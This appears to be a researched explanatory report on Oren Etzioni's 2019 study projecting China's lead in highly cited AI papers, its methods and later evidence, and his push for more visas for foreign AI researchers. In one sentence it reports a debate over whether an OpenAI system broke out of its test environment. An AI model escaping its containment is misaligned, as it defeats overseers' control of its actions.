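# Oren Etzioni on US–China AI competition and the immigration of AI researchers

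## Who is Oren Etzioni, and why did he compare Chinese and American AI research?

Oren Etzioni is an American computer scientist, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington and the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. In March 2019 he and Field Cady published an AI2 study comparing Chinese and American research papers on artificial intelligence. They projected that China would soon have more of the field's most-cited papers than the United States. That year Etzioni also urged the US government to make it easier for foreign AI researchers to come and stay. He was still writing about the two countries' rivalry in July 2026.

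Etzioni's interest in citations is connected to his interest in visas. The 2019 study credits a paper to the country where its authors work, regardless of their nationality, so a government that changes where researchers settle also changes the count.

### Career and interests

Etzioni joined the University of Washington in 1991, right after his doctorate. The university credits him with helping to pioneer several ways for software to find and use information on the web, including comparison shopping and "machine reading", the automatic extraction of facts from text. He also founded companies, including Farecast, an air fare prediction service that Microsoft bought in 2008. In September 2013 Paul Allen, Microsoft's co-founder, chose him to build AI2. He ran it until 30 September 2022 and then became an adviser and board member, according to AI2's profile page, *Oren Etzioni*. He later founded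 TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that offered a web tool for spotting political deepfakes. Early in 2025 the organisation said it was closing the tool and making the underlying technology open source.

Etzioni's business interests are relevant to how his later articles are read. He co-founded Vercept, a Seattle start-up whose software operates a computer by looking at the screen, as a person would. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought it in February 2026. GeekWire's *Anthropic acquires Vercept in early exit* describes him as an early investor as well, and quotes him as pleased to have had "a positive return" but disappointed that the company was "throwing in the towel". Neither side disclosed the price, and The American Bazaar reported that he would not join Anthropic with the rest of the team.

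Etzioni has also been a venture partner at Madrona, a Seattle venture capital firm, since 2000, according to Madrona's *Oren Etzioni*. Madrona became a small investor in Anthropic as part of the Vercept deal and holds OpenAI stock from an earlier sale, according to the firm's *Vercept Joins Anthropic*. Both companies compete with Chinese developers and recruit researchers from abroad, so Madrona stands to gain if Washington helps American AI companies.

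None of this explains what he wrote in 2019, seven years before the sale, when his interest was more like an employer's. AI2 and the start-ups that came out of it needed AI researchers, and Madrona had invested in at least one of those start-ups, xnor.ai.

Etzioni has long doubted that superintelligent machines threaten humanity. In *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni (2026) explains where he disagrees with the MIT professor Max Tegmark. The two had debated whether an OpenAI system's breakout from its test environment was a case of rogue AI or human error.

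### AI2, Semantic Scholar and China's 2017 plan

Allen founded AI2 to do AI research for the common good, and it grew to more than two hundred people under Etzioni. One of its best-known products is Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers released in 2015. The Semantic Scholar team was well suited to study citations because it had already developed a way to distinguish citations that matter to a paper from those made in passing. For the 2019 study, the team took its data from the Microsoft Academic Graph, Microsoft's database of papers, authors and institutions, although MIT Technology Review reported at the time that the researchers had used Semantic Scholar.

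In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It called for China to keep pace with the world's leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Cady and Etzioni open *China May Overtake US in AI Research* with the 2030 goal and present their analysis as a response to it. They also found that Chinese AI research had begun to rise long before the plan, with China passing the United States in the number of AI papers as early as 2006, so the plan can't have caused most of the trend they describe.

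Washington had nothing comparable until February 2019, when President Trump signed an executive order on AI. GZERO Media's *The US Finally Has An Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Sort of)* called the order the closest his administration had come to a national strategy, and noted that it arrived nearly two years after Beijing's. The order set up an "American AI Initiative" covering research, workforce training and international engagement. In *US finally moving towards AI strategy* (2019), published by the Washington think tank ITIF, two analysts welcomed the order but thought it did not go far enough. The White House was also planning to cut science funding at the time. Etzioni told MIT Technology Review that the country urgently needed to spend more on AI research and to commit to visas for AI students and experts. He meant the study as a wake-up call to the government, and asked whether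 the next Google would start in China if the United States fell to second place.

To make that case, Cady and Etzioni looked directly at the most-cited papers. China already published more papers, but a sceptic could reply that the extra ones were minor. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, had shown in 2018 that other researchers were citing Chinese papers more and more often. But Cady and Etzioni point out that a country's average citation rate can rise because it publishes more middling papers, or fewer poor ones, without any change at the top.

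### How citation shares work

A citation is a reference in one paper to another. Researchers cite work they have built on, tested or argued against, so a paper's citation count roughly measures how much others have used it. Raw totals favor older papers, because a paper from 2010 has had eight more years to collect citations than one from 2018. Cady and Etzioni adopted the usual remedy of ranking papers only against others from the same year. A top-10% paper is in the most-cited tenth of all AI papers from its year, and a top-1% paper is in the most-cited hundredth. A country's share of a group of papers is the percentage that have at least one author affiliated with an institution in that country.

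Suppose the world publishes 100 AI papers in a year. The ten most cited are the top-10% papers, and the most cited is the only top-1% paper. The figures below are invented.

| Group of papers | Authors in the US but not China | Authors in China but not the US | Authors in both | Authors in neither | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 24 | 34 | 4 | 38 | 28% | 38% |
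| Top 10% (10 papers) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 40% | 30% |
| Top 1% (1 paper) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

In this imaginary year, China publishes more papers, but the United States publishes more of the most-cited ones. People assumed roughly this pattern in 2019, and Cady and Etzioni wanted to know how long it would last.

The joint paper in the middle row might be the work of one professor in Seattle and another in Beijing. A paper counts fully toward a country's share if at least one author works there, so this one adds ten percentage points to both the American and the Chinese share. The United States then has 40%, China 30% and papers with authors in neither country 40%, which adds up to 110% because the joint paper is counted twice. Giving each country half of the joint paper would change their shares to 35% and 25% and bring the total to 100%, but the gap between them would still be ten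 points, because a joint paper adds the same amount to each side. Such papers were also rare in the real data, at about 5.5% of American AI papers.

The example also shows why immigration matters to the result. Suppose the only author of one of the three papers with American but no Chinese affiliations is a Chinese citizen who earned a doctorate in California and stayed. If that researcher had gone home and written the same paper in Beijing, the American share of the top ten would be 30% instead of 40%, and China's would be 40% instead of 30%, putting China ahead.

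A real year has far more papers than this, so one person's move makes no visible difference. Researchers published over 143,000 AI papers in 2018, so about 14,300 were in the top 10% and 1,430 in the top 1%. Chance still affects the smaller group more, which makes its trend less reliable.

Citations also often take a year or more to appear, because someone has to read the paper, finish work that uses it and get that work published. Cady and Etzioni used a version of the database from February 2019, when papers from December 2018 were about two months old. Many papers that young have few citations or none, and one or two more can put a paper in the top tenth.

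This delay makes citations a lagging indicator, meaning that they show a change only some time after it happens. Cady and Etzioni infer that their figures may understate China's rise. That inference is weaker for papers from the same year, since Chinese and American papers have had the same few months to collect citations. The delay puts China at a disadvantage only if its papers take longer to get noticed, perhaps because its laboratories are newer and less well known. The inference is stronger for research capacity in general, because a laboratory that opened in Shenzhen in 2017 would have had very little for anyone to cite by early 2019, however good its staff.

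Waiting longer would not fix every problem with citation counts. A paper can be cited often because it supplies a useful dataset, or because many people want to correct it. Researchers may also favour work from their own country, which would give a country with many authors extra citations simply because of their number. Cady and Etzioni said that the Semantic Scholar team would look into this.

The method also weights every paper in a group equally, so a paper that opens up a field counts the same as one that barely makes the top tenth. Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor who set up Microsoft's and Google's research outposts in China, raised a related objection. He told MIT Technology Review that by measures of individual citations, the United States still had the vast majority of the most influential scientists. He asked whether deep learning, the technique behind most of today's AI, would exist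 without Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, researchers based in Canada and the United States. Cady and Etzioni concede that American researchers were firmly ahead in best-paper awards at conferences.

Finally, citation counts leave out research that companies keep private, and they don't measure chip quality or product sales. A country could lead in top-10% papers and still trail in the AI systems that people use.

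### From student visa to permanent residence

Whether a foreign researcher's papers count as American depends partly on a series of permits. Under the rules in force in 2019, foreign AI students usually entered the United States on an F-1 student visa. After graduating, they could work on the same status for a year under Optional Practical Training, or for three years if their degree was in science or engineering. Staying longer usually meant getting an H-1B, the main temporary US work visa for skilled foreign workers. The employer had to apply for it, and companies competed for 85,000 new visas a year, 20,000 of them for people with an American master's degree or doctorate. When applications exceeded places, the government held a lottery. Universities and non-profit research organisations could hire outside the limit. An H-1B normally lasted up to six years, during which the employer could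 sponsor the researcher for permanent residence, the "green card". People born in any one country could receive only about 7% of these green cards each year, so applicants from India and China often waited many years.

### His main interventions, by date

- February 2019: in *Wired*, two days after Trump's executive order, Etzioni argues that it lacks a way to bring in more foreign AI talent.
- March 2019: with Field Cady, he publishes the AI2 study projecting that China will overtake the United States in the most-cited AI papers.
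- December 2025: in an article that Blaze Media (2025) republished from RealClearPolitics, he describes the two countries as "on a collision course over AI".
- July 2026: Etzioni (2026), in *The missing half of Trump's AI strategy*, calls the president's challenge to the AI industry to compete worldwide "a healthy start".

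## How did the 2019 study project that China would overtake the United States, and was it right?

Cady and Etzioni calculated each country's share of the most-cited AI papers for every year up to 2018, fitted a straight line to the last five years, and projected when the American and Chinese lines would cross. They projected that China would take the lead in the most-cited 50% of papers in 2019, the top 10% in 2020 and the top 1% by 2025. The projection for the top 10% was right to within a year or two. The projection for the top 1% is harder to judge, because researchers who define AI differently found that China took the lead as early as 2018, while the United States was still slightly ahead in a Stanford count of the hundred most-cited papers of 2024.

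### From two million papers to three dates

The analysis covers more than two million journal and conference papers that Microsoft's database filed under "artificial intelligence". Cady and Etzioni ranked the papers by Microsoft's estimated citation counts, and they got very similar results when they used only known citations.

They then assigned each paper to a country, mostly by the web addresses of its authors' institutions. An institution counted as American if its site ended in .com or .edu. It counted as Chinese if its site ended in .cn or .hk, or if its name contained "China", "Chinese" or one of eleven other words, mostly place names such as Beijing, Wuhan and Shenzhen. A paper needed only one author at such an institution to count as American or Chinese. A paper written in Simplified Chinese counted as Chinese whoever wrote it.

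China passed the United States in the number of AI papers in 2006, during a surge that began around 2001 and peaked in 2010. The United States still had a larger share of the top 10% of papers in 2018, but its share had fallen from 47% in 1982 to 29%, while China's had risen to 26.5%.

That left a gap of 2.5 percentage points. The time a gap takes to close is its size divided by the number of points it shrinks each year. At 2 points a year, 2.5 points take a year and a quarter, and at 1 point a year they take two and a half years. These rates are only an illustration, because the text of the study gives no slopes. The projected date of early 2020 implies a rate of a little over 1 point a year if the 2018 figures stand for the start of that year, and a little over 2 if they stand for the end. (A fitted line need not pass exactly through the last point, so the true slope could be somewhat different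 again.)

The 2025 date was less certain because it extended five years of data seven years ahead and depended on a tenth as many papers. If we treat the papers as random draws, a 30% share of the roughly 14,300 papers in the 2018 top tenth has a typical chance error of about 0.4 percentage points, while the same share of the 1,430 papers in the top hundredth has an error of about 1.2 points. Errors of that size in a few of the five years can tilt the trend line enough to move a distant crossing considerably.

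Growth rates in publication also change. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2020), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, searched Elsevier's Scopus database for 64 AI keywords. In the curves they fitted, Chinese output grew by about 34% a year until it matched American output, then by only 7% or 8% a year. American output grew by about 11% a year throughout. A projection made in 2008 by extending China's curve would have greatly overestimated its output in 2018.

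The three RAND researchers also say China overtook the United States in number of papers in 2008 or 2009, two or three years after the date AI2 gives. They counted only papers in English, which probably explains part of the difference. When they searched for "machine learning", Scopus returned 4,365 papers from China, while a Chinese repository returned 10,733 for the same term in Mandarin.

### Problems with the country and subject rules

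As Cady and Etzioni describe their rule, an American institution whose web address ends in .gov or .org does not count as American. That excludes papers from NASA, many national laboratories and AI2 itself (allenai.org), unless a co-author worked at a university or a company. Including these papers would raise the American share, so China would overtake the United States later. If they added one percentage point to the American share of the top tenth, the gap in 2018 would have been 3.5 points instead of 2.5. With the gap closing by 2 points a year, China would have moved ahead half a year later.

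The .com rule errs in the other direction because it counts German and Korean companies as American, along with Chinese companies such as Alibaba. Cady and Etzioni acknowledge the problem with Alibaba and show that it is small, because only 5.2% of American papers and fewer than 2% of Chinese ones had any .com affiliation.

They were more puzzled that Microsoft Research Asia, a well-known laboratory in Beijing, was missing from their list of leading Chinese institutions. They suspected a defect in Microsoft's data, but their own rule might explain the omission, because the laboratory's name contains none of the listed words and Microsoft's address ends in .com. If so, the rule counted the laboratory's papers as American, and correcting the mistake would bring forward the date when China overtakes the United States.

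Joint US–Chinese papers are rare in the field as a whole but common among the most-cited papers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later compared the two countries' papers in the most-cited 5% and found that joint papers made up 24% of each country's total in 2019. Because these papers count toward both totals, they don't change the gap between the two countries.

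Papers written with third countries can change the gap between China and the United States. Under AI2's rule, a paper with one author in Nanjing and five in Toronto counts as a full Chinese paper. Across the sciences, 33% of China's internationally co-authored papers are among the most-cited tenth, compared with 10% of its other papers, according to CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*. China's share of top papers would therefore look smaller if each country got credit only for its own authors' contribution.

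The subject label may matter most. In the CSET brief *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) identified AI papers with a language model trained on the subject labels researchers give their own preprints. The model was based on SciBERT, which came from AI2. Their set of papers and the set under Microsoft's label overlapped by only 29%, so two teams starting from these two sets could follow identical steps and still count largely different papers.

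Cady and Etzioni called raw citation counts a noisy measure and planned to repeat the work with Semantic Scholar's count of influential citations. CSET looked at whether researchers favour their compatriots and found that highly cited Chinese papers got 35% of their citations from outside China, but that American papers still did better internationally. If only foreign citations were counted, China would presumably overtake the United States later.

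### Reactions in 2019

Etzioni told GeekWire that Chinese AI research was "startling in quantity and quality". TechNode's *China may overtake the US with the best AI research* (2019) treated the projection as confirmation that China was on course to match American expertise by 2020, and said all two million papers came from China, when they came from around the world. Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?* was more careful. It gave the two 2018 shares and noted that the projection depended on the trend continuing.

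Kai-Fu Lee agreed that China was catching up but expected it to take longer than the study projected. "There's definitely momentum," he said in MIT Technology Review's *China may overtake the US with the best AI research*, "but the time horizon is farther out." The best-paper awards supported his view, although Cady and Etzioni considered the committees' choices somewhat idiosyncratic and named Chinese winners at three major conferences between 2012 and 2017.

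Conference papers in general also support Lee. CSET found that China's share of papers at 13 leading AI conferences rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019, while the American share fell from 55% to 51%. The gap narrowed from 42 points to 20. At that pace, China would overtake the United States at those conferences in about 2027.

### Did China pass on schedule?

Several groups have since compared the two countries' most-cited AI papers. The Japanese newspaper group Nikkei did so with Elsevier, and KrASIA republished the results. Dror Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, a chart he keeps on his personal site, uses a method close to AI2's and data from OpenAlex, the open database that succeeded Microsoft's. The newest figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

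| Count | What counts as AI | What counts as a top paper | Who gets credit for a joint paper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cady and Etzioni | Microsoft's "artificial intelligence" label | Top 50%, 10% and 1% of the year's AI papers | Each country, in full | Crossings projected for 2019, 2020 and 2025 |
| Murdick and colleagues | A language model's classification, English papers only | Top 1%, including all ties | Nobody, if the authors span two of China, the US and the EU | China ahead from 2018 |
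| CSET | CSET's own collection, preprints included | Top 5% | Both countries | Level in 2019 |
| KrASIA (Nikkei and Elsevier) | About 800 keywords | "Top 10%" by citations | Unstated | China ahead from 2019 |
| Poleg | OpenAlex's AI subfield | Top 10% of the year's AI articles | Each country, in full | China ahead in 2022 |
| Stanford HAI | An automatic classifier of computer science topics | The year's 100 most-cited papers | Each country, in full; Hong Kong separate | US ahead in 2024, 46 to 41 |

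None of these covers the most-cited half of papers, so the 2019 date for that group remains unchecked. But China was almost certainly ahead by 2021, when it published 43,000 AI papers by Nikkei's count, about twice the American number. Even if 70% of American papers had been in the top half, China would have needed only 35% of its own there to match that number.

For the most-cited 10% of papers, Poleg's chart is the closest match to the original measure. He ranks AI papers only against each other and gives a country full credit for a paper with even one author there. He also waits three years for citations to build up, which removes much of the noise that affected AI2's figures for 2018. China leads in 2022, his latest year, which confirms that it overtook the United States but doesn't show exactly when.

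In the Nikkei count, China passed the United States in 2019 and by 2021 had 7,401 top papers, about 70% more than the American total. But its "top 10%" may be a looser group than AI2's. Another Elsevier analysis, reported in Times Higher Education's *Collaborate globally to retain strength in AI research, UK urged* (2026), placed 18.2% of the world's AI papers in the top 10%, which is possible only if Elsevier ranks AI papers against a wider body of research. If it did the same for Nikkei, the group is closer to the top fifth of AI papers, and Murdick and colleagues note that lower thresholds generally favour China. China could therefore have passed the United States in that group in 2019 and in the true top tenth in 2020 or 2021.

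China may have gained more slowly in AI2's own figures. CSET lists a May 2021 AI2 follow-up by Jiangjiang Yang and Etzioni, "China is closing in on the US in AI research", among the analyses that found Chinese AI papers increasingly influential. The title suggests that the United States still led on at least one of their measures, more than a year after China was projected to overtake it in the top tenth of papers. However, CSET itself found that the two countries were at parity in the top 5% in 2019. That is a stricter test than the top tenth, and it suggests that China overtook the United States in the top tenth on time or early.

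In *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, Hung (2025) finds that China has recently led in both high-impact papers and volume, even when credit for each paper is divided among its authors' countries. Under this method, a paper with four American authors, one Chinese and one French counts as four-sixths of a paper for the United States and one-sixth for China. Under AI2's rule, it would count as a whole paper for both.

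### The top hundredth

Murdick and colleagues tested the boldest projection. In their data, China passed the United States in the top 1% in 2018, a year in which Cady and Etzioni still had the United States ahead. Murdick's team at CSET suggests three causes for the difference: the two studies defined AI differently, assigned 10% of the papers to different countries, and treated ties in citation counts differently. Such ties are very common, and Murdick's team kept every tied paper, which makes the top group larger and so tends to favour China.

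The team also dropped papers that American and European researchers had written together, which probably helped China because American researchers have closer ties to other leading AI producers than Chinese researchers do. The team considered the effect small because only 4% of all papers came from more than one country. But collaborations are far more common among highly cited papers, as CSET's 24% figure shows, so the effect on the top 1% could be much larger. This makes the 2018 date doubtful as evidence against AI2's projection of 2025.

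Whether and when China overtook the United States also depended on the branch of AI. Murdick and colleagues dated China's lead to 2017 in computer vision and 2019 in robotics, but in language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, China had not caught up by the end of their data in 2019. A similar pattern appeared later in generative AI. According to ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024), the two countries had each published about 12,000 generative AI papers as of 2023, but only one of the ten most-cited institutions was Chinese, while five were American.

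Stanford HAI's figures cover the most recent years. Among each year's hundred most-cited AI papers, the American count fell from 64 in 2021 to 58 in 2022, 50 in 2023 and 46 in 2024, while China's went from 33 to 34, 34 and 41. The gap shrank from 31 papers to 5. A gap of five papers in a hundred could easily be due to chance, and the 2024 papers are still gathering citations.

Counting Hong Kong as part of China, as Cady and Etzioni did, could put China ahead of the United States. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the top hundred papers in 2024. Any of those 15 that also had mainland co-authors would already be among China's 41. If at least six had no mainland co-authors, China would have been ahead under AI2's rule.

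The top hundred of about 258,000 papers make up the top 0.04%, a much smaller group than the top 1%. China generally does better as the group widens, so given its near-parity in the top hundred, it probably already led in the top 1% by 2024. If so, the projected date of 2025 was slightly too late. However, none of these counts applies AI2's rules to the top 1%, and papers from 2025 have had too little time to collect citations for a firm answer.

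Some of the American decline may also come from companies publishing less of their research. Hung points to AI researchers leaving American universities for technology companies, whose work is less likely to reach the databases. In Stanford HAI's top hundred, industry's contribution fell from 19 papers in 2022 to 6 in 2024, while the American count fell by 12. The two drops may not involve the same papers, but if they largely do, China gained on the United States in those years partly because American companies published less.

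## What was his case for admitting more foreign AI researchers, and does the evidence support it?

In February 2019 Etzioni asked the US government for a special visa programme for AI students and experts. He argued that American AI depends on researchers from abroad and that the Trump administration was driving them away. The evidence for that dependence is strong, but how much visa rules affect where researchers work is less clear. The United States now attracts a much smaller share of China's best researchers than it did in 2019, but China has also become a better place to do AI research. Most of the Chinese researchers who had already settled in America stayed.

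### What he asked for in 2019

President Trump's executive order on AI, signed on 11 February 2019, directed federal agencies to put more resources into AI research and to share data, models and computing power with researchers. It also required agencies that fund education to give American citizens preference in their AI programmes. In a Vox article that Low (2019) reposted as *Better AI or Less Immigration*, Sigal Samuel pointed out that the order does not contain the words "immigration" or "visa".

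Etzioni responded two days later in *Wired* with *What Trump's Executive Order on AI is Missing*. He proposed "10,000 new visas for AI specialists", along with further visas for people in other areas of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (quoted in VentureBeat, 2019). The quotation leaves unclear whether he meant 10,000 a year. If he did, the programme would have added about 12% to the annual limit of 85,000 new H-1B visas.

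He also objected to what the administration was already doing. It had tightened the vetting of H-1B applications in 2018, and lawyers were reporting more refusals. In March 2019 he told GeekWire that the government was "using various ways to discourage immigration of students and scholars" and had to stop. Cady and Etzioni end their 2019 study by writing that recent obstacles to recruiting and keeping foreign students and scholars would probably speed up the trend toward Chinese supremacy in AI research, but they give no migration data to support this.

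Etzioni had seen the benefits of hiring foreign researchers at AI2, where nearly two-thirds of the research scientists came from abroad. VentureBeat lists eleven of their home countries, including India, Iran, Israel and Germany but not China. As a non-profit, AI2 was probably already exempt from the H-1B limit, so extra visas would have helped companies more than AI2, though slow processing and refusals would have hurt both.

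His case depends on four claims: that progress in AI comes from a fairly small pool of researchers, that many of the best are foreign, that visa policy affects where they work, and that those who don't come to the US strengthen America's rivals.

### How much American AI depends on people from abroad

Kai-Fu Lee asked whether deep learning would exist without Hinton and LeCun, which suggests that a few people matter enormously. But to admit those few, a government must recognise them in advance. Zachary Arnold of CSET doubted that it could when a radio programme asked him about a proposed AI visa. In remarks that CSET published, he said that many of the fundamental figures in American AI came "as children, as dependents, as refugees". A visa for established experts would have missed them. Arnold's objection is a reason to admit more kinds of people than Etzioni proposed.

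Ten thousand visas also make more sense if AI needs a broad workforce rather than a few geniuses. The Economist argued in March 2026 that a large pool of researchers makes breakthroughs more likely and helps new technology spread.

The best data on where researchers come from cover people with papers at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, studied the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The Economist then applied the same method to 600 papers from December 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors. A "top" researcher in these studies is anyone with a paper at the conference, which accepts about a fifth to a quarter of submissions. "Origin" means the country of a person's first degree, so someone born in Hangzhou who went to college in Ohio counts as American.

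The table's figures come from The Economist and from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), except for one number for 2022, which comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | nearly half | 50% |
| First degree from the US | 20% | – | 12% |
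| Working in the US | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Share of those working in the US whose first degree is from China | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who remained in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

By 2025, as many of the conference's authors at American institutions had a first degree from China as from America. The conference may not represent the whole field. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while America's leading researchers increasingly work in laboratories that publish little. These differences probably exaggerate China's lead in 2025, but they are no reason to think American institutions rely less on foreigners than the table suggests.

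Evidence from companies is less complete, but it also suggests that many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. According to a leaked list, half the researchers in Meta's "superintelligence lab" came from China. Of the 483 people OpenAI credited for its GPT-5 model, who included marketing and design staff, 15% had at least one Chinese degree. The Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025), which argues for admitting more skilled immigrants, reports that most people in the United States with doctoral-level AI training were born abroad and that immigrants founded two-thirds of the top AI start-ups.

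### Whether visas decide where researchers work

The table can be used to estimate how well the United States attracts researchers from China. In 2019, 56% of authors with a Chinese first degree were studying or working at American institutions. In 2025, about 22% were working in the United States. They made up about 11% of all authors (35% of the 32% who worked in the United States), while half of all authors had started in China.

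If the rate had stayed at 56%, researchers from China working in America would have made up 28% of all authors instead of 11%. The American share of the world's top researchers would then have been about 49%, well ahead of China's. This is the strongest support in the data for Etzioni's concern. It also shows how much the American share depended on the choices of Chinese graduates, whom he barely mentioned when describing AI2.

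The estimate doesn't show why they chose differently. American policy is one reason. The Economist mentions visa uncertainty, cuts to research funding and growing suspicion of Chinese researchers' loyalties. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions in China. But China had also become more attractive. Its universities had risen in the world rankings, and government schemes offered returning scientists more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year, plus research grants and help with housing. Researchers who had gone back told The Economist about good jobs and being near their families.

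Those who had already settled in America were much less likely to leave. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. During those six years, Washington had discussed banning all Chinese students, and prosecutors had brought a series of cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

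Before most of this happened, about nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years, as CSET found in data running to 2018. With a sample of only 100 people, 87% is too close to 90% to show any decline. But these researchers already had jobs and publications in America, so their loyalty is a poor guide to what a 22-year-old in Beijing will do. There are signs that newer graduates are more mobile. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. (Some of that rise may come from people who stayed in America and took jobs at companies that don't publish.)

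Remco Zwetsloot and his CSET colleagues studied thousands of recent graduates of American AI programmes in 2019. They found that 80% of the international students stayed, and that immigration rules influenced the decision alongside job prospects and personal considerations. Zwetsloot told Axios, in *A threat to American AI talent*, that raising the number of visas would do much more to keep the best people than changing who gets the existing ones. That supports the part of Etzioni's proposal calling for more visas.

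### Who gains when researchers go elsewhere

A Chinese researcher who leaves America usually strengthens China. The ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who returned to China include two company founders, two leaders at large technology firms and five professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in China in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download, and many American start-ups now build on them. Etzioni allowed for such shared benefits in 2019, when he told MIT Technology Review that AI research is "not a zero-sum game".

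Samuel argued in Vox that if America admitted fewer foreign researchers, China would employ more of them. This is plausible for Chinese citizens, but much less so for the Indians, Israelis and Germans at AI2. Researchers from countries other than China are more likely to end up in a country friendly to the United States. Canada, for example, introduced a fast-track visa for skilled workers in 2017, and professors at the University of Toronto reported 70% more international applications that autumn than a year earlier. The claim that admitting fewer researchers would strengthen America's rivals therefore depends mostly on Chinese researchers, who are also the group that most worries people who criticize immigration on security grounds.

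China also needs American training less than it used to. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek R1, the model that surprised Western developers in January 2025, had a degree from outside China. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* (2026) concludes that people who never left the country are building China's most advanced AI. Etzioni's proposal would probably achieve less today than in 2019, because a more generous visa can't attract people who don't want to move. The case for keeping Chinese students out is also weaker, because they can now learn the same skills at home.

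### Objections about pay and security

Many opponents of skilled immigration worry about its effect on American workers, whatever it does for American AI. In November 2025, the Fox News presenter Laura Ingraham told Trump that "you can't flood the country" with foreign workers by the tens or hundreds of thousands and still raise Americans' wages (Reason, 2025). Trump agreed that immigration lowers pay for low-skilled Americans but said the country also had to bring in talent.

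The nationalist magazine Chronicles rejects that answer. Its article *Trump's Trade Focus Muddles His Immigration Agenda* says Trump wants America to win "as a state and an economy, not so much as a people", and calls it wrongheaded to hope that giving American jobs to H-1B workers will make the country win. This disagreement is partly about values, so someone who holds the magazine's view could accept all of Etzioni's evidence about research and still oppose the visas he proposes.

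Reason replies to Ingraham with the economist David Card's study of Miami, where 125,000 Cuban refugees arrived within a few months in 1980 with almost no effect on the wages or employment of less-skilled workers. That is weak evidence about AI researchers, who are few, highly paid and in demand from a small number of employers. A more relevant argument comes from *High-skilled Immigration* (2025), in which economists at the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, say that admitting more skilled people raises growth, saves taxpayers money and reduces inequality. It could reduce inequality partly by holding down the highest salaries, in which case some American AI specialists would earn less than they otherwise would, while other workers gained. Ten thousand visas might affect pay in a narrow specialism but could hardly do so across a labour market of more than 160 million people.

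Security critics fear that the United States is educating its competitors. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, wrote in a headline, "We trained China's AI researchers." Its article contrasts Chinese universities in 2021, which it says "were diffusing, not innovating", with those in 2025, by which time a team from a Chinese university and the technology company ByteDance had won a best-paper award at NeurIPS.

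Critics who want tighter controls also point to theft. CSET accepts that illicit technology transfer is a serious threat, sometimes involving foreign visitors, but doubts that screening can identify the few offenders. Screening also makes immigration slower, costlier and less predictable for everyone else. Better screening would not have stopped Yang Zhilin, who broke no rule by going home with what he had learned. The only way to prevent that kind of transfer is to turn students away, and on Sheehan and Zhuang's figures the United States would then lose nearly nine researchers who would have stayed for every one who would have returned to China. Whether that loss outweighs the benefit depends on how much more some researchers contribute than others. If one founder of a leading laboratory is worth more than nine good engineers, comparing numbers alone underestimates the risk of admitting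 students, but it also underestimates what America loses by turning away a future founder who would have stayed.

### What Washington did

Etzioni did not get his visa programme, and immigration policy became more restrictive for the rest of Trump's first term. In June 2020 Trump stopped applicants outside the country from getting H-1B and several other work visas until the end of the year, arguing that this would free jobs for Americans during the pandemic. CSET reported that more than a third of H-1B holders had an AI-related degree, and noted that Etzioni had asked for looser rules the year before. Etzioni does not appear to have commented publicly on immigration since 2019.

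President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI came closer to Etzioni's position. According to the text published by the American Immigration Lawyers Association, it gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to review and clarify immigration routes for AI experts, including visas and green cards for people of "extraordinary ability" and a scheme for start-up founders. The department also had to continue modernising the H-1B programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking American Competitiveness* lists other provisions, including a programme to attract AI talent from abroad. But the order could not raise the number of H-1B visas, because Congress sets the limit. For the same reason, Trump could not have created 10,000 additional visas by executive order in 2019.

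During the 2024 campaign, Trump promised to support skilled immigration, partly for the sake of AI. He revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, and his administration then created new barriers for international students, as Wang and Turner Lee (2025) describe in *Trump's immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership*. At an AI event in July 2025, someone asked the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, how the administration meant to recruit the world's best AI talent. He largely avoided the question, according to Kraus (2025) in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*.

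In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on employers for each new H-1B petition. A large AI company could pay that for a researcher it badly wanted, but a university or a young start-up would struggle to. Less than two months later Trump defended H-1B visas on Fox News, which Rogelberg (2025) described in Fortune as an apparent change of position.

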